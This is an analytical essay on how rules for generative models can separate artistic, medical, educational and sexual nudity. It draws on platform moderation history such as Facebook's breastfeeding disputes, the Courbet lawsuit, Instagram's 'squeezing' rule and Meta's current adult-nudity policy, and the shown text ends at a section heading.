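# Separating art, medical, educational and sexual content in rules for generative models: lessons from platform moderation

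## What is a content norm for a generative model, and why look to social platforms?

A content norm is a rule about what a generative model may produce or a social platform may show, and under what conditions. Companies whose models write text or make pictures on request need such norms for nudity and sex. These norms are hard to write because the same picture can be used in medicine, art, journalism or pornography.

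A clinic asks an image model for a picture of an adult woman's bare breast, seen from the front in even light, to illustrate a leaflet on self-examination. A teacher wants the same picture for a life-drawing class, a newspaper for a report on cancer screening, and the owner of a pornographic site for the front page. A developer may well want to help the clinic and refuse the site owner, but the requests differ in their purpose, audience and accompanying words, not in the picture itself. A norm that mentions only body parts treats all four requests alike, so a developer who follows it must either refuse the clinic or serve the pornographic site.

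A model also has little way to find out the purpose behind a request. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), its account of how it writes down intended behaviour, that an assistant can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation or intent. Anyone can add "for a leaflet" to a request, whether or not it is true. So a norm about nudity has to settle which purposes are acceptable and how much weight to give a stated purpose.

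Sexual content involving minors is prohibited whatever its purpose, so disputes over context concern only adults. According to the blogger thezvi's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, OpenAI's February 2025 rules reserve the category of prohibited content for sexual content involving minors alone.

### Where a specification acts

A model specification is a developer's written account of how its model should behave, for use in training, testing or public accountability. OpenAI describes its Model Spec as "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it sets out the behaviour the company wants but not how engineers produce it. OpenAI wrote it mainly for human readers, while Anthropic wrote its counterpart, which it calls a constitution, largely for its model Claude to learn from.

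Such a text can first affect the answer to the clinic's request when the model is trained. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude uses the constitution's principles to criticise and revise its own answers during training. Anthropic says Claude also uses the document to write synthetic training data, which is material that a model produces for later training.

The model then receives the request along with system instructions, which the business deploying the model places before the user's words. A hospital might state that its staff need anatomical pictures, and a school might rule out nudity altogether. OpenAI ranks instructions by their source in what it calls a chain of command. Neither the business nor the user can override a hard rule, but either can change a default.

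Developers can also add filters using a classifier, a program that assigns content to a category such as nudity, usually with a confidence score. They can run it on the prompt before the model answers and on the finished picture before the user sees it.

These layers can conflict. The specification may permit the leaflet while a filter blocks the picture, and the clinic sees only a refusal and cannot tell which layer caused it. OpenAI says openly that its Spec describes the model, and that monitoring and policy enforcement are separate parts of the product. A published specification is therefore good evidence of what a developer intends but weaker evidence of what a user will get. When the model itself refuses a request that its norms permit, the error is called over-refusal.

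### Rules and standards

A rule lists the features that determine the outcome of a case, and an observer can check for them. "No visible female nipples" is a rule, and two strangers will agree on whether the breast picture breaks it. A standard gives an aim or some factors for the decision-maker to weigh. An example is "Allow nudity when the public interest in showing it outweighs the harm", which two careful people can apply to the newspaper's picture and reach different decisions.

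Meta's *Our approach to newsworthy content* describes a post by a Brazilian federal deputy about a fire in a historic cinema. The post criticised the government for neglecting the cinema and underfunding the film industry, and it included a short clip from the film *Xica da Silva* in which female nipples are visible. Meta's rules required it to remove the clip, but it left the post up because the deputy was discussing the film's artistic value and criticising public policy. Meta judged that this outweighed the potential for harm.

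The deputy received an allowance, which is permission that a platform's specialists grant case by case to content that breaks the written rule. An exception is a published condition under which a platform permits what it otherwise bans. An exception for breast self-examination would cover the clinic's leaflet from the start, while an allowance would help only if the leaflet reached a specialist.

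Rules are easy to apply, and people can see in advance where they stand. Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) that rules offer more up-front transparency, though it prefers a different approach. Rules handle unforeseen cases poorly. Standards can accommodate such cases, but they are applied less consistently and take more work. Meta, for example, admits that judging newsworthiness "can be highly subjective". It documented only 44 such decisions across all its policies between June 2024 and June 2025, 20 of them for politicians, while it acts on millions of pieces of content every day on the same platforms.

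Real specifications mix rules and standards. Anthropic's constitution is a judgement-based specification, made mainly of standards and the reasons behind them. OpenAI combines hard rules and defaults with lists of considerations for grey areas, which it calls decision rubrics. It also includes short worked examples that pair a difficult prompt with an acceptable and an unacceptable answer.

OpenAI also argues against relying on a model's intelligence alone. Intelligence can replace detailed rules in mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, but it does not determine which trade-offs between values a model should make. And if the only norm were "be helpful and safe", people would have no specific text to debate when they disagree about what a model should refuse. This argument applies strongly to nudity, because whether a nude is art or titillation is partly a question of value, and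 people would still disagree about it even if models were more capable.

### Two senses of "generalise"

Anthropic argues for judgement because models must handle new situations. A spokesperson told Fortune that models should "generalize and apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules". Generalising here means giving the intended answer in cases that a norm's writers, or the training data, did not cover. These two kinds of case raise separate questions, which need different evidence.

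Reading the text of a norm can show whether it allows a request. Suppose a norm bans nudity except in photographs of breastfeeding and of surgical scars, and a clinic asks for a three-dimensional model on which blind patients can learn self-examination by touch. Neither exception covers this request, but a standard that permits nudity for health instruction would.

The other question is whether the trained model learned the standard as intended. A model trained on that same generous standard may have picked up the wrong cue, such as treating clinical vocabulary as the mark of a permitted request. It would then refuse a nurse who writes plainly but produce pornography when the request is worded clinically. Someone has to test the model on requests unlike those it trained on to find this error, because reading the standard won't reveal it. OpenAI acknowledges in general terms that a model can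 give the right outputs in training "for unintended reasons" and then fail when the situation changes. It adds that no training process can cover all the unusual cases that arise in real use, and it has released a set of test scenarios, Model Spec Evals, partly to check whether its models interpret the Spec as the company intended.

A broad principle does well in the first sense almost by definition, because it names fewer features and so covers more cases, but it may still do badly in the second. The spokesperson's sentence conflates the two senses, as does much of the debate over rules and judgement.

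### How a platform moderates

A platform deals with the breast picture after somebody has posted it, among millions of other posts. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), a machine-learning model first predicts whether a post breaks a policy. A separate system then determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a human reviewer. Reviewers' decisions are then used to train the technology. Meta warns that a system that is too aggressive removes millions of innocent posts, while one that is not aggressive enough misses a screenshot of a banned image.

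Meta's *Detecting violations* states that the company's technology removes the vast majority of violating content before anyone reports it, and that more than 15,000 reviewers handle the cases it passes on. In at-scale review, automated systems and front-line reviewers apply fixed instructions to very large volumes of content. Escalation means passing a case to specialists, who may weigh context and grant allowances.

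Meta's *How review teams work* uses an image of adult nudity as its example of a post that a reviewer can judge just by looking, and bullying as its example of a case where context is key. That is a fair description of nudity if the rule is about visible nipples, but it causes trouble for the clinic, the art teacher and the newspaper, because a reviewer can't tell them from the site owner just by looking.

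Meta deliberately limits how much judgement its front-line reviewers exercise. In a case about news reporting on a dangerous organisation, it told the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews its content decisions, that it prefers reviewers not to infer a user's intent. Meta said that avoiding such inferences reduces subjectivity and bias and keeps its policies scalable. Under the policy in that case, the default is removal when intent is unclear. Two reviewers still removed the post wrongly, and Meta could not explain why because moderators do not have to record reasons beyond a classification.

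The Oversight Board examined cross-check, a Meta programme that gives listed users' posts extra review before removal. It found that ordinary users' posts are much less likely to reach reviewers who can apply all of Meta's rules, including the exceptions. An exception for medical nudity can therefore do little for a small clinic if its posts don't reach those reviewers.

Meta announced in 2026 that it would use advanced AI models for more of its content moderation. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better explanations to users, but warned that such systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. The change makes the platform's problem more like the developer's, because in both cases a language model has to apply a written norm with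 only part of the context.

### The Oversight Board

Meta, then called Facebook, announced the Oversight Board in 2018. According to the Board's own *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, people inside the company had accepted that groups of executives should not make such consequential decisions alone. The Board selected its first cases in October 2020 and had 20 members from around the world in July 2026 (Oversight Board, 2026).

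Meta funds the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust. It put in $130 million in 2019 and announced another $150 million in 2022, according to the Board's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Co-chair Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that a further sum secures operations through 2028. Under the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), Meta selects the trustees, but they have no say in cases, and nobody may remove a member over a content decision. The Board's independence therefore looks solid in any single case. It looks less solid over a decade, because Meta can decline to give more money, though it cannot take back what it has given. Quartz (2026) reported that talks over the Board's future role, including possible work for other companies, remained unresolved.

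The person who posted the content or someone who reported it can appeal to the Board. They need an active account and must first exhaust Meta's own appeals, after which they have fifteen days to file. Meta can also refer cases it considers significant and difficult. A committee of the Board chooses which cases to hear, and a panel of five hears each standard case, including at least one member from the region the content mainly affects. The panel reads the user's statement and Meta's rationale, may consult outside experts, and drafts a written decision that includes any dissent. The whole Board then reviews the draft, aiming to finish within ninety days of announcing the case.

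Oversight Board panels test Meta's action against the company's policies, values and human rights commitments, and they sometimes find fault with the policy itself (Oversight Board, *How we do our work*). Under the original design, set out in Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019), panels are generally expected to defer to past decisions, which makes the record something like case law.

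The Board's ruling on the content itself binds Meta. The company must restore, keep or remove the post within seven days unless doing so could violate the law. It must also look for "identical content with parallel context" and act on it where it has the technical and operational capacity. Because the context must also match, a ruling that restores a breast picture in a health campaign does not protect the same picture on a pornographic page.

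The Board can order Meta to restore a picture, but it can only recommend that Meta change the rule it used to remove the picture. Policy advisory opinions, in which the Board answers a general question from Meta, are not binding either. Meta must reply publicly within sixty days but may reject the advice.

Meta often follows the Oversight Board's recommendations. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026) count more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and say Meta has adopted about 75 per cent of the recommendations in whole or in part. This is the Board's own count, and "in part" may include very limited adoption.

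### What the record offers a developer

OpenAI compares its Model Spec to a written constitution, which cannot foresee every case and needs rulings to fill the gaps. Platforms already have such rulings, including several on non-sexual nudity. Each began with a dispute over a real post, which is a better test of a norm than an example made up by the norm's author. The Oversight Board had to give reasons that outsiders could criticize, and Meta had to respond publicly, so a reader can trace a rule from the complaint against it to its later revision.

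Developers offer little that compares. In *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Board member Nossel complains that Anthropic does not appear to plan to give users reasons when principles conflict, and counts written decisions among the Board's main innovations. Nossel, Yoshino and Lemos are not neutral, because the Board has sought work with AI companies. In July 2026 it published a study of AI models and free expression, which Bell (2026), in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, described as an attempt to extend its influence beyond Meta. The three are also recommending the Board as an institution, but a developer can learn from its decisions on nudity without setting up a board of its own.

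The record is also an unrepresentative sample. By July 2022 the Oversight Board had received more than a million appeals and issued 25 binding decisions, and its committee chooses cases for reasons such as their importance and value as precedent. The cases are therefore useful for finding where a norm fails, but not for estimating how often. Some of the precedents will also not carry over to generative models, because a platform judges pictures that other people made, whereas a developer's own model makes the pictures.

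## Which disputes taught platforms to tell nudity from sexual content?

Most of the exceptions that platforms make for nudity began when a company removed a picture and enough people objected that the company either rewrote its rule or admitted that it had misapplied it. Between 2007 and 2022, mothers, a French schoolteacher, a newspaper editor, several museums, sex educators and a model all started disputes of this kind, mostly with Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, or its subsidiary Instagram.

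### Breastfeeding and the nipple rule

In 2007 Kelli Roman, a mother in California, noticed that Facebook had deleted a photograph of her nursing her daughter. She wrote to ask why, got no answer, and started a Facebook group called "Hey Facebook, Breastfeeding is Not Obscene", according to *Raging Against the Machine* (Myers West, 2017), a study of the campaign. The group had more than 97,600 members by its first big protest, ABC7 New York reported. On 27 December 2008 over 11,000 users changed their profile pictures to an image of a nursing mother, and a handful of women nursed their babies outside Facebook's headquarters.

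Facebook's spokesman called breastfeeding "a natural and beautiful act" but said a photograph broke the terms of use if it showed a nipple or areola. According to NetFamilyNews, the company also said it took no action on breastfeeding photographs unless another user complained. So if two mothers posted the same prohibited photograph, Facebook could remove one and leave the other up because only one had drawn a complaint.

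Facebook also removed paintings of breastfeeding. In March 2010 the artist Kate Hansen posted a Madonna and Child, showing a woman breastfeeding, to a Facebook group for portrait artists, and Facebook removed it. Hansen assumed this was a mistake and posted it again with some others from the series. Facebook removed them all and told her she had posted something hateful, threatening or obscene, according to Rhizome's *Painting of Breastfeeding Removed from Facebook*.

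Facebook held its position for years. In February 2012, mothers again protested outside its offices over deleted photographs and disabled accounts (Conley, 2012, *Breastfeeding Advocates Protest Facebook With Nurse-In*). In 2013, more than 21,000 people signed a petition by breast cancer survivors about photographs of mastectomy scars. Facebook replied that the vast majority of such pictures already complied with its policies. In June 2014, the activist Soraya Chemaly reported that Facebook had quietly added exceptions for breastfeeding and mastectomy scars. In the new guidelines, Facebook conceded that its policies could be "more blunt than we would like".

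The exceptions did not change the underlying rule that a woman's nipple was nudity and a man's was not. Campaigners using the hashtag #FreeTheNipple had argued from sex equality, and they gained nothing. Some of them turned to satire, which also tested the rule fairly. The artist Micol Hebron circulated a cut-out picture of a male nipple for women to paste over their own, which left a photograph about as revealing as before but made it comply. She also pointed out that Instagram was presuming to know people's gender from a photograph. When Instagram took down a picture of the model Chrissy Teigen, she reposted it with a filter that made it look like an oil painting, a joke about the exception for art.

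Myers West concludes that whether users got their pictures back depended on how publicly visible they were. Instagram quickly restored the singer Rihanna's account and blamed a technical glitch, although her photographs clearly broke the rule. Heather Bays, a maternity photographer, recovered hers only after drawing attention to the case on other sites. The study covers one famous campaign and leaves out smaller ones, whose members probably fared worse.

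### Why Facebook wrote rules

A test as crude as "visible areola" looks perverse when applied to a photograph of a nursing mother. The legal scholar Kate Klonick interviewed the people who ran early moderation at Facebook and YouTube and explained why they ended up with such tests.

Charlotte Willner, who moderated content at Facebook in its early years, recalled that before late 2008 most of the training amounted to "Feel bad? Take it down." The written guidance was about a page long. It listed things to delete, including Hitler and naked people, without a framework explaining why. In the terms used here, this approach was a rough standard. It was workable while most reviewers were recent graduates in California, judging posts by mostly American college students.

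Klonick gives three causes for its collapse. The number of users and posts grew very fast. Users came to include people from all over the world, who disagreed about what was offensive. And Facebook came to rely on large teams of reviewers with different backgrounds, first through its Dublin office and then, from 2010, in Hyderabad. Dave Willner, who wrote most of Facebook's first full rulebook in 2009, about 15,000 words of it, said that forty reviewers told to delete all racist speech would not agree on what was racist. He wanted a post to get the same decision whoever reviewed it, which meant replacing value judgments with things a reviewer could see. For example, he said you can ask people to delete photographs with orange hats in them, but not photographs with ugly clothes.

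YouTube's rules also became more detailed. In 2006, ten people enforced its terms of service using a one-page list of bullet points. By 2011, outsourced moderators were using a booklet of rules, which the company kept revising, often by adding exceptions.

According to Klonick's history, rules on nudity were fairly easy to teach because a body part is either visible or not, but rules on sexualised pictures of clothed people were harder. When Facebook trained its team in India, the trainers listed observable features that made a picture too sexual, then told reviewers to also remove anything else that felt sexual or pornographic. Within a day or two, according to the policy manager Jud Hoffman, the team was removing photographs of open-mouthed kissing. This is an anecdote from a manager whose job was writing rules, but it is a good illustration of how reviewers applying a loose standard can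 remove pictures its writer didn't mean to ban, because they have a different idea of what is sexual.

Art posed a different difficulty, and Willner's answer to it has lasted. "There are no art pixels", he told Klonick, meaning that nothing in an image marks it as art. Most art shows nothing close to what platforms ban, so reviewers first check for nudity and consider whether a picture is art only if they find it. Several later disputes were about whether a picture with nudity counted as art.

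### A painting in court

On 27 February 2011 the schoolteacher Frédéric Durand-Baïssas posted a photograph of Gustave Courbet's *L'Origine du monde* (*The Origin of the World*), an 1866 painting of a reclining woman's torso and genitals, on Facebook. A few hours later Facebook deactivated his account. He sued in Paris to get the account back and for €20,000 in damages. Facebook replied that its terms required him to sue in California. In 2015 a Paris court rejected that argument, and an appeal court agreed. The early ruling concerned only jurisdiction, as Artnet News makes clear, although some reports say he won his case.

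The judgment on the merits came in March 2018. Stapley-Brown (2018), in *French court makes mixed ruling in Courbet ‘censorship’ case*, reports that the court found Facebook at fault for closing the account without giving reasonable notice or reasons. It awarded no damages. Durand-Baïssas had opened a new account the same day and had not proved that he lost his contacts. He also had not proved that Facebook closed the account because of the painting. As the law firm CMS's *L’Origine du monde et le devenir de l’art sur un réseau social* points out, the court therefore never ruled on whether a platform may remove a work of art. Durand-Baïssas prepared an appeal, and in 2019 the parties settled, with Facebook donating an undisclosed sum to Le MUR, a street art association.

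By then, Facebook had changed its rule without a court order. In 2015 it announced that nudity in artworks was acceptable, Nordot reports, and during the case it said that the Courbet had a place on its site. So the lawsuit is a weaker precedent on art than its fame suggests. Its firmest holding is that French consumer law entitled a user to a warning and an explanation, even from a company that might have been free to ban the picture.

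### A war photograph and the first public-interest allowance

Nick Ut's 1972 news photograph *The Terror of War* shows children fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. One of them, nine-year-old Kim Phuc, is burned and naked. Nobody in the dispute thought the photograph sexual. In 2016 the Norwegian writer Tom Egeland posted it on Facebook with a link to a piece on photographs that had changed the history of warfare. Facebook removed it and suspended him. When the newspaper *Aftenposten* reported the suspension and used the photograph, Facebook asked the paper to blur or remove it. B&T's *Zuckerberg Accused Of Abusing Power As “World’s Most Powerful Editor”* quotes the rule Facebook cited, which covered bare genitals, buttocks and female breasts in any photograph of a person, whatever its purpose.

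In an open letter to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, the paper's editor, Espen Egil Hansen, refused to take the picture down (republished in Law 2016, *#DearMark*). Facebook also removed it from the page of Norway's prime minister. *Facebook to reinstate censored image of 'napalm girl'*, in The Independent, reports that the company first defended the removal by saying that, although the photograph was iconic, it was hard to allow an unclothed child in one picture and not in others. Within hours Facebook reversed its decision. It said that, because of the picture's place in history, the value of letting people share it outweighed the value of protecting them by removing it (Fortune 2016).

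Facebook relied on its rules in its first defence, then weighed competing considerations in its second. The following month it extended this approach to other cases, promising to allow newsworthy items even when they broke its standards, according to ITPro's *Facebook might stop censoring some newsworthy content*. That promise led to the newsworthiness allowance that Meta later used to keep up the Brazilian deputy's film clip.

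The change did little to help people the company had not noticed. Dave Willner told Klonick that Facebook had probably removed the same photograph thousands of times before, and Klonick knew of no earlier case in which it had relented. The 2016 case differed because a well-known author, a national newspaper and a prime minister had posted the photograph. The case also does not set a precedent for making new pictures, because Facebook restored one existing photograph of a real event and kept its prohibition on sexual content involving minors.

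### Museums, filters and advertisements

Facebook removed a picture of the Venus of Willendorf, an 11-centimetre Stone Age figurine of a nude woman, even though its exception for art was two years old. The Italian arts activist Laura Ghianda had posted the picture in December 2017. She lost four appeals, The Art Newspaper reported. In January, the Natural History Museum in Vienna, which owns the figurine, protested that no artwork should be banned for nudity, and its director told reporters that no visitor had ever complained. Facebook apologised around the beginning of March. According to Cultural Property News' *Art in the Time of Facebook*, Facebook also wrongly described the post as an advertisement.

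Facebook's rule already allowed Ghianda's post, so the company did not change it. Facebook had failed to recognise that the post showed a statue, and four appeals did not correct the mistake.

In July 2018 the Flemish tourist board wrote to Zuckerberg that Facebook kept rejecting paintings by Peter Paul Rubens, including an advertisement showing Christ's body in *The Descent from the Cross*. Most museums in Flanders signed the letter. According to Blooloop, Facebook's advertising policy banned sexually oriented content and included artistic and educational nudes in that category, except for statues. A museum could therefore post a Rubens nude but could not pay to promote it. Facebook said it was open to discussion, according to ArtDependence's *Open Letter from Visit Flanders to Mark Zuckerberg about Rubens’ Breasts* (2018).

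A stricter rule for advertisements is easy to defend, since people don't choose to see them. But the museums reasonably objected to the label. Facebook could have told them that it didn't want nudity in advertising, but its policy instead classified Rubens's paintings as sexual content.

### Tumblr and the sex educators

Starting on 17 December 2018, Tumblr, a blogging site known for tolerating erotica, banned photographs and videos showing genitals or "female-presenting nipples", and any depiction of sex acts, including drawings. It still allowed written erotica, as well as nudity in art such as sculpture and illustration, in content about breastfeeding, birth or health, and in political or newsworthy speech. These exceptions were close to those Facebook had conceded over ten years.

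Despite these exceptions, the classifier Tumblr used to find banned images also flagged harmless pictures, and users soon filled the site with examples. Gay and transgender users, many of whom had built communities there, said the ban affected them most. In 2022 Tumblr settled with New York City's human rights commission over that complaint and agreed to review its appeals and its classifier for bias. In November 2022, under a new owner, it allowed nudity again behind a label that users apply to their own posts, but still banned visual depictions of explicit sex. Its owner said app stores and payment companies made a full return to the earlier rules impossible. The new policy separated nudity from sex, which the 2018 policy had grouped together as "adult content". Other companies have also struggled to maintain this distinction. Twitch, a live-streaming site, relaxed its rule on artistic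 nudity in December 2023 and withdrew the change within days.

Earlier versions of Meta's policy *Adult nudity and sexual activity* banned explicit descriptions of sex but exempted educational ones. Sex educators complained that Instagram removed or hid their posts anyway, and many wrote "seggs" instead of "sex" to try to avoid the filters. In April 2019 Instagram announced that it would limit the reach of posts it considered inappropriate even if they broke no rule, and gave sexually suggestive posts as an example. An exemption from the removal rule doesn't protect educators from this limit, and they have no removal to appeal.

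Advertising rules were stricter still. In 2022 the Center for Intimacy Justice, an advocacy group, surveyed 60 businesses and organisations working on women's sexual and reproductive health, and all of them reported that Facebook had rejected their advertisements. An advocacy group's survey is likely to attract people with grievances, so it can't show how common rejection was. That autumn Meta rewrote its advertising rule to say that it permits advertisements for sexual health, but it still excluded those that focus on sexual pleasure, which is a good part of what sex educators teach.

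### How "squeezing" became curved fingers

In the summer of 2020, Instagram removed photographs of Nyome Nicholas-Williams, a Black plus-size model from Britain, and kept removing them as they were reposted. The photographs showed her topless with her arms across her chest. She began a campaign with Alexandra Cameron, who had taken them, and the activist Gina Martin.

The removals fell under Meta's rule on sexual activity, not its nipple rule. The policy then listed "squeezing naked female breast" as a sexual activity, alongside erections and the use of sex toys, with an exception for breastfeeding. An Instagram spokesperson said squeezing "can be most commonly associated with pornography", Dazed reported. So a woman who had covered her breasts with her arms lost her picture because the platform treated her arms as squeezing them.

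Nicholas-Williams disputed what the picture meant. "But a fat Black woman celebrating her body is banned?" she asked in an interview with the Observer quoted by Fashion Magazine. She also complained of unequal treatment, saying Instagram left up millions of pictures of very naked, thin white women. Cameron supported her, saying she had posted many photographs of white women wearing less that nobody had reported or deleted.

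Instagram apologised, said it had applied its policy incorrectly, and in October 2020 changed the policy on both platforms. The new policy allowed "content where someone is simply hugging, cupping or holding their breasts", Engadget reported. The company then had to distinguish this from squeezing, which the revised policy defined as a grabbing motion, made with curved fingers, that shows "both marks and clear shape change" of the breasts. Meta's current policy repeats that definition word for word, along with the exception for breastfeeding.

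Meta developed the definition in stages. It wanted to keep pornography off its platforms, but a reviewer cannot see from a picture why somebody made it, so the company chose an action it associated with pornography, squeezing breasts. Reviewers had to interpret "squeezing" too, and they applied it to a woman holding herself, so the company broke the action down into fingers, marks and shape. Each stage made the rule easier to apply but moved it further from its purpose. A reviewer can now decide the case without knowing who the woman is, what she meant or where the picture will appear. A pornographer can comply by asking the model to straighten her fingers, while a woman who grips her breast in a joke about a badly fitting bra breaks the rule. The new wording also drops "naked", so read literally, it covers her even if she is fully dressed.

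Small differences in the wording of such a policy have large effects. When Instagram announced the change, its spokesperson said that a picture would break the rules if somebody grabbed with bent fingers or if the breasts had clearly changed shape, according to InsideHook. The written policy requires all three of curved fingers, marks and a change of shape. A woman with large breasts who folds her arms across them changes their shape, as a woman with smaller breasts might not, without curving her fingers or leaving a mark. She would break the spokesperson's version of the rule, partly because of her size, but not the written version. Reviewers work from internal instructions, so the public texts do not show which version they followed.

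That example is close to what the campaigners had been saying. Stephanie Yeboah, a writer who supported them, told VICE that larger bodies "are held to a different standard than everybody else's". The company denied discriminating by race. NDTV reported that Instagram did not directly answer the charge of bias and instead pointed to its wider work on equity. Cameron's comparison is the best public evidence because one photographer posted both sets of pictures, but it can't rule out other causes, such as more users reporting a picture that had become well known. The new definition narrowed what reviewers could call squeezing. It could not show whether they had been finding it more often in pictures of Black women or fat women, or prevent uneven reporting and removal under another rule.

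Even a clear exception only helps if the system making the decision applies it. In the same month that Instagram changed the squeezing rule, its automated systems removed a Brazilian user's breast cancer post, although a written exception allowed it. The Oversight Board later overturned the removal.

### Consistent rules and their authors' biases

Willner's rulebook was meant to stop forty reviewers from each imposing their own values. Klonick thinks training can prevent this, and cites experiments in which the legal scholar Dan Kahan gave people legal problems designed to trigger political bias. Judges largely agreed on the answers whatever their politics, and lawyers did so to a lesser degree, while law students and the general public tended to follow their political views.

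The objection is that somebody still chose the values that reviewers learned to apply. Klonick reports that American lawyers steeped in free-speech law oversaw the early policies at Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, and describes Facebook's supposedly neutral norms as distinctly American. One of Facebook's trainers wanted parameters clear enough to teach the job to a person who had never seen anything outside their own village. If that works, reviewers everywhere apply the company's idea of indecency instead of their own. They could apply a rule that female nipples are nudity and male nipples are not with perfect consistency, and still treat women differently from men in every decision. Chemaly made this kind of complaint about Facebook, saying it broadly allowed pictures that made women into sexual objects but mostly removed those in which women represented their own bodies.

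Other complaints concern enforcement. Lapham's Quarterly's *Facebook's Literary Offenses* (2018) describes filters that flagged women with only their backs or shoulders bare, while more explicit pictures of men stayed up, though no rule called for this. As in Ghianda's case, the remedy was better enforcement, not the policy change sought by campaigners against the nipple rule.

The case against written rules is weaker than it looks, because the alternative in these disputes was also biased. "Feel bad? Take it down" left the decision to the feelings of whoever was on shift, and the team in Hyderabad showed how quickly those could diverge from what the company wanted. Written rules reflect their writers' biases too, but other people can read the rules and dispute them. Because Instagram's rule was written down, Nicholas-Williams and her colleagues could ask the company to stop treating a held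 breast as a sexual act, and it changed the wording.

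## How do platform rules sort art, medicine, education and sex today?

The squeezing rule is one line in Meta's long *Adult nudity and sexual activity* policy. As of late November 2026, the policy sorts pictures by what they show, their medium, their context and the viewer's age. Depending on these factors, Meta removes the post, shows it only to adults behind a warning label, shows it only to adults without a label, or shows it to everyone with a label. Pictures that the policy doesn't describe stay up without a label or age limit.

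### What is visible

Meta's policy bans visible genitals, anuses and female nipples, as well as close-ups of buttocks, with exceptions. It classifies sexual activity partly by whether genitals are visible. Sex is "explicit" if they are and "implicit" if, say, a sheet covers them. Meta normally removes photographs of either, but it lets adults see implicit sex in recognised fiction. It can therefore leave up a still of implicit sex from a well-known film, even though it would normally remove a couple's own photograph of the same scene.

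Most of these rules rely on features that a reviewer can check, but they still leave gaps. Meta removes content showing visible genitals even when a "digital overlay" obscures them, yet it allows adults to see "nudity covered only by digital overlay". A black bar across someone's genitals seems to fit both rules, and the public text doesn't make clear which one applies.

Other rules require judgement. Meta limits a picture to adults if its focus is a person's crotch, buttocks or breasts. According to the Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, a 2026 decision mainly about consent, Meta applied this rule to a video of a woman in a tight dress. Meta reasoned that she drew attention to her crotch by moving her legs and adjusting her clothes, a judgement on which two reviewers could easily disagree.

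### How context changes the outcome

The same body part can lead to almost any of the outcomes, depending on why it is in the picture. For visible female nipples, the policy works like this:

| Context | What Meta does | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Breastfeeding | Leaves it up | Everyone |
| Protest | Leaves it up | Everyone |
| Medical or health, including mastectomy | Adds a label | Everyone |
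| Real-world art with nudity as its focus | Adds a label | Adults |
| Famine, genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity | Adds a label | Adults |
| None stated | Removes it | Nobody |

In an exception to the medical row, Meta has, since an undated revision, shown nipples in the context of gender confirmation surgery only to adults, with a label. Everyone can still see a cancer survivor's chest behind a label. The two pictures may show equally little, so how revealing they are can't explain the difference. Meta mentions "increased restrictions" in its note on the change but gives no reason for them.

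Education has no row because the policy gives it no separate exception. The introduction mentions people who share nudity for "educational or medical reasons", but the rules themselves refer only to a medical or health context. Older versions exempted digital images of sexual activity posted in "an educational or scientific context". Meta later changed this to medical awareness, scientific discourse or discussion of sexual health, and then narrowed it to "a medical or health context". The exception still covers a sexual health clinic, but not a life-drawing teacher who posts a photograph of a nude model, even if the caption clearly explains the lesson.

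Age limits narrow the health exception further. Meta counts an erection as sexual activity, so only adults may be able to see a clinic's drawing of how to put on a condom, even if the clinic made it for school-leavers.

Meta applies a second policy to advertisements. It bars nudity in them even where an ordinary post could show it, but also says that advertisements showing nipples in medical, health or breastfeeding contexts should target people over 18, which only makes sense as an exception to the ban. The policy also allows "certain exceptions in ads related to art and health" but lists none for art, so a museum that wants to advertise a Rubens nude has little more to rely on than the Flemish museums had in 2018.

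### What counts as real-world art

Meta allows "real-world art that depicts nudity such as photographs of paintings, sculptures etc." It removes nudity in digital imagery, including AI-generated images, whether or not the person looks real.

Suppose four artists depict the same reclining woman with bare breasts. The first paints her in oils and posts a photograph of the canvas, which Meta labels and shows to adults. The second draws her on a tablet, the third asks an image model for a nude in the style of Rubens, and the fourth photographs a live model. Meta's written policy requires it to remove the last three images unless another context, such as protest, applies. The exception for art protects painted or sculpted objects, and artistic merit doesn't affect whether a work qualifies.

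This test is a sensible answer to Dave Willner's complaint that there are "no art pixels", because a reviewer can recognise a statue without judging its artistic merit. But reviewers must also tell a photograph of a painting from a digital image that imitates one, which is hard when an image model can reproduce brushstrokes and canvas weave. The policy also doesn't specify how to treat a photograph of an AI-generated nude that someone has printed, framed and hung on a wall.

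Older versions of Meta's policy banned nudity only in pictures of "real nude adults". Meta later explained that the policy focused on photorealistic imagery (pictures that look like photographs or videos of real people) and that it would treat unclear cases as photorealistic. A further undated revision extended the ban to all digital imagery.

Meta's stated reasons don't fully explain that last step. Meta removes sexual imagery by default to prevent people from sharing non-consensual or underage content. This is a good reason to remove a realistic picture of someone whose age and consent nobody can check, but a weaker reason to remove an obviously stylised drawing of an imaginary adult. Meta also wants to protect viewers who are sensitive to nudity, but they might object just as much to an oil painting. The ease of generating nudes in bulk may have influenced the decision, though the policy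 doesn't mention it.

Realism still matters elsewhere in Meta's rules. In a medical or health context, Meta removes photorealistic images of explicit sex but shows adults a drawing or diagram of the same act, with a label. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Meta began requiring labels on realistic AI-generated content but exempted content that is obviously unreal. Realism is the right test for the labeling rule because the rule is meant to stop people being fooled.

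Sorting by medium means that the same scene can get different age limits. Under Meta's rules, a photograph of a woman breastfeeding has no listed age limit. A painting of the same scene, such as the Madonna that Facebook removed from Kate Hansen's page in 2010, could be limited to adults if a reviewer decided that nudity was its focus, because the rule on art exempts only medical and health contexts. It seems unlikely that Meta intended this.

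### The changes of May 2025 and the satire provision

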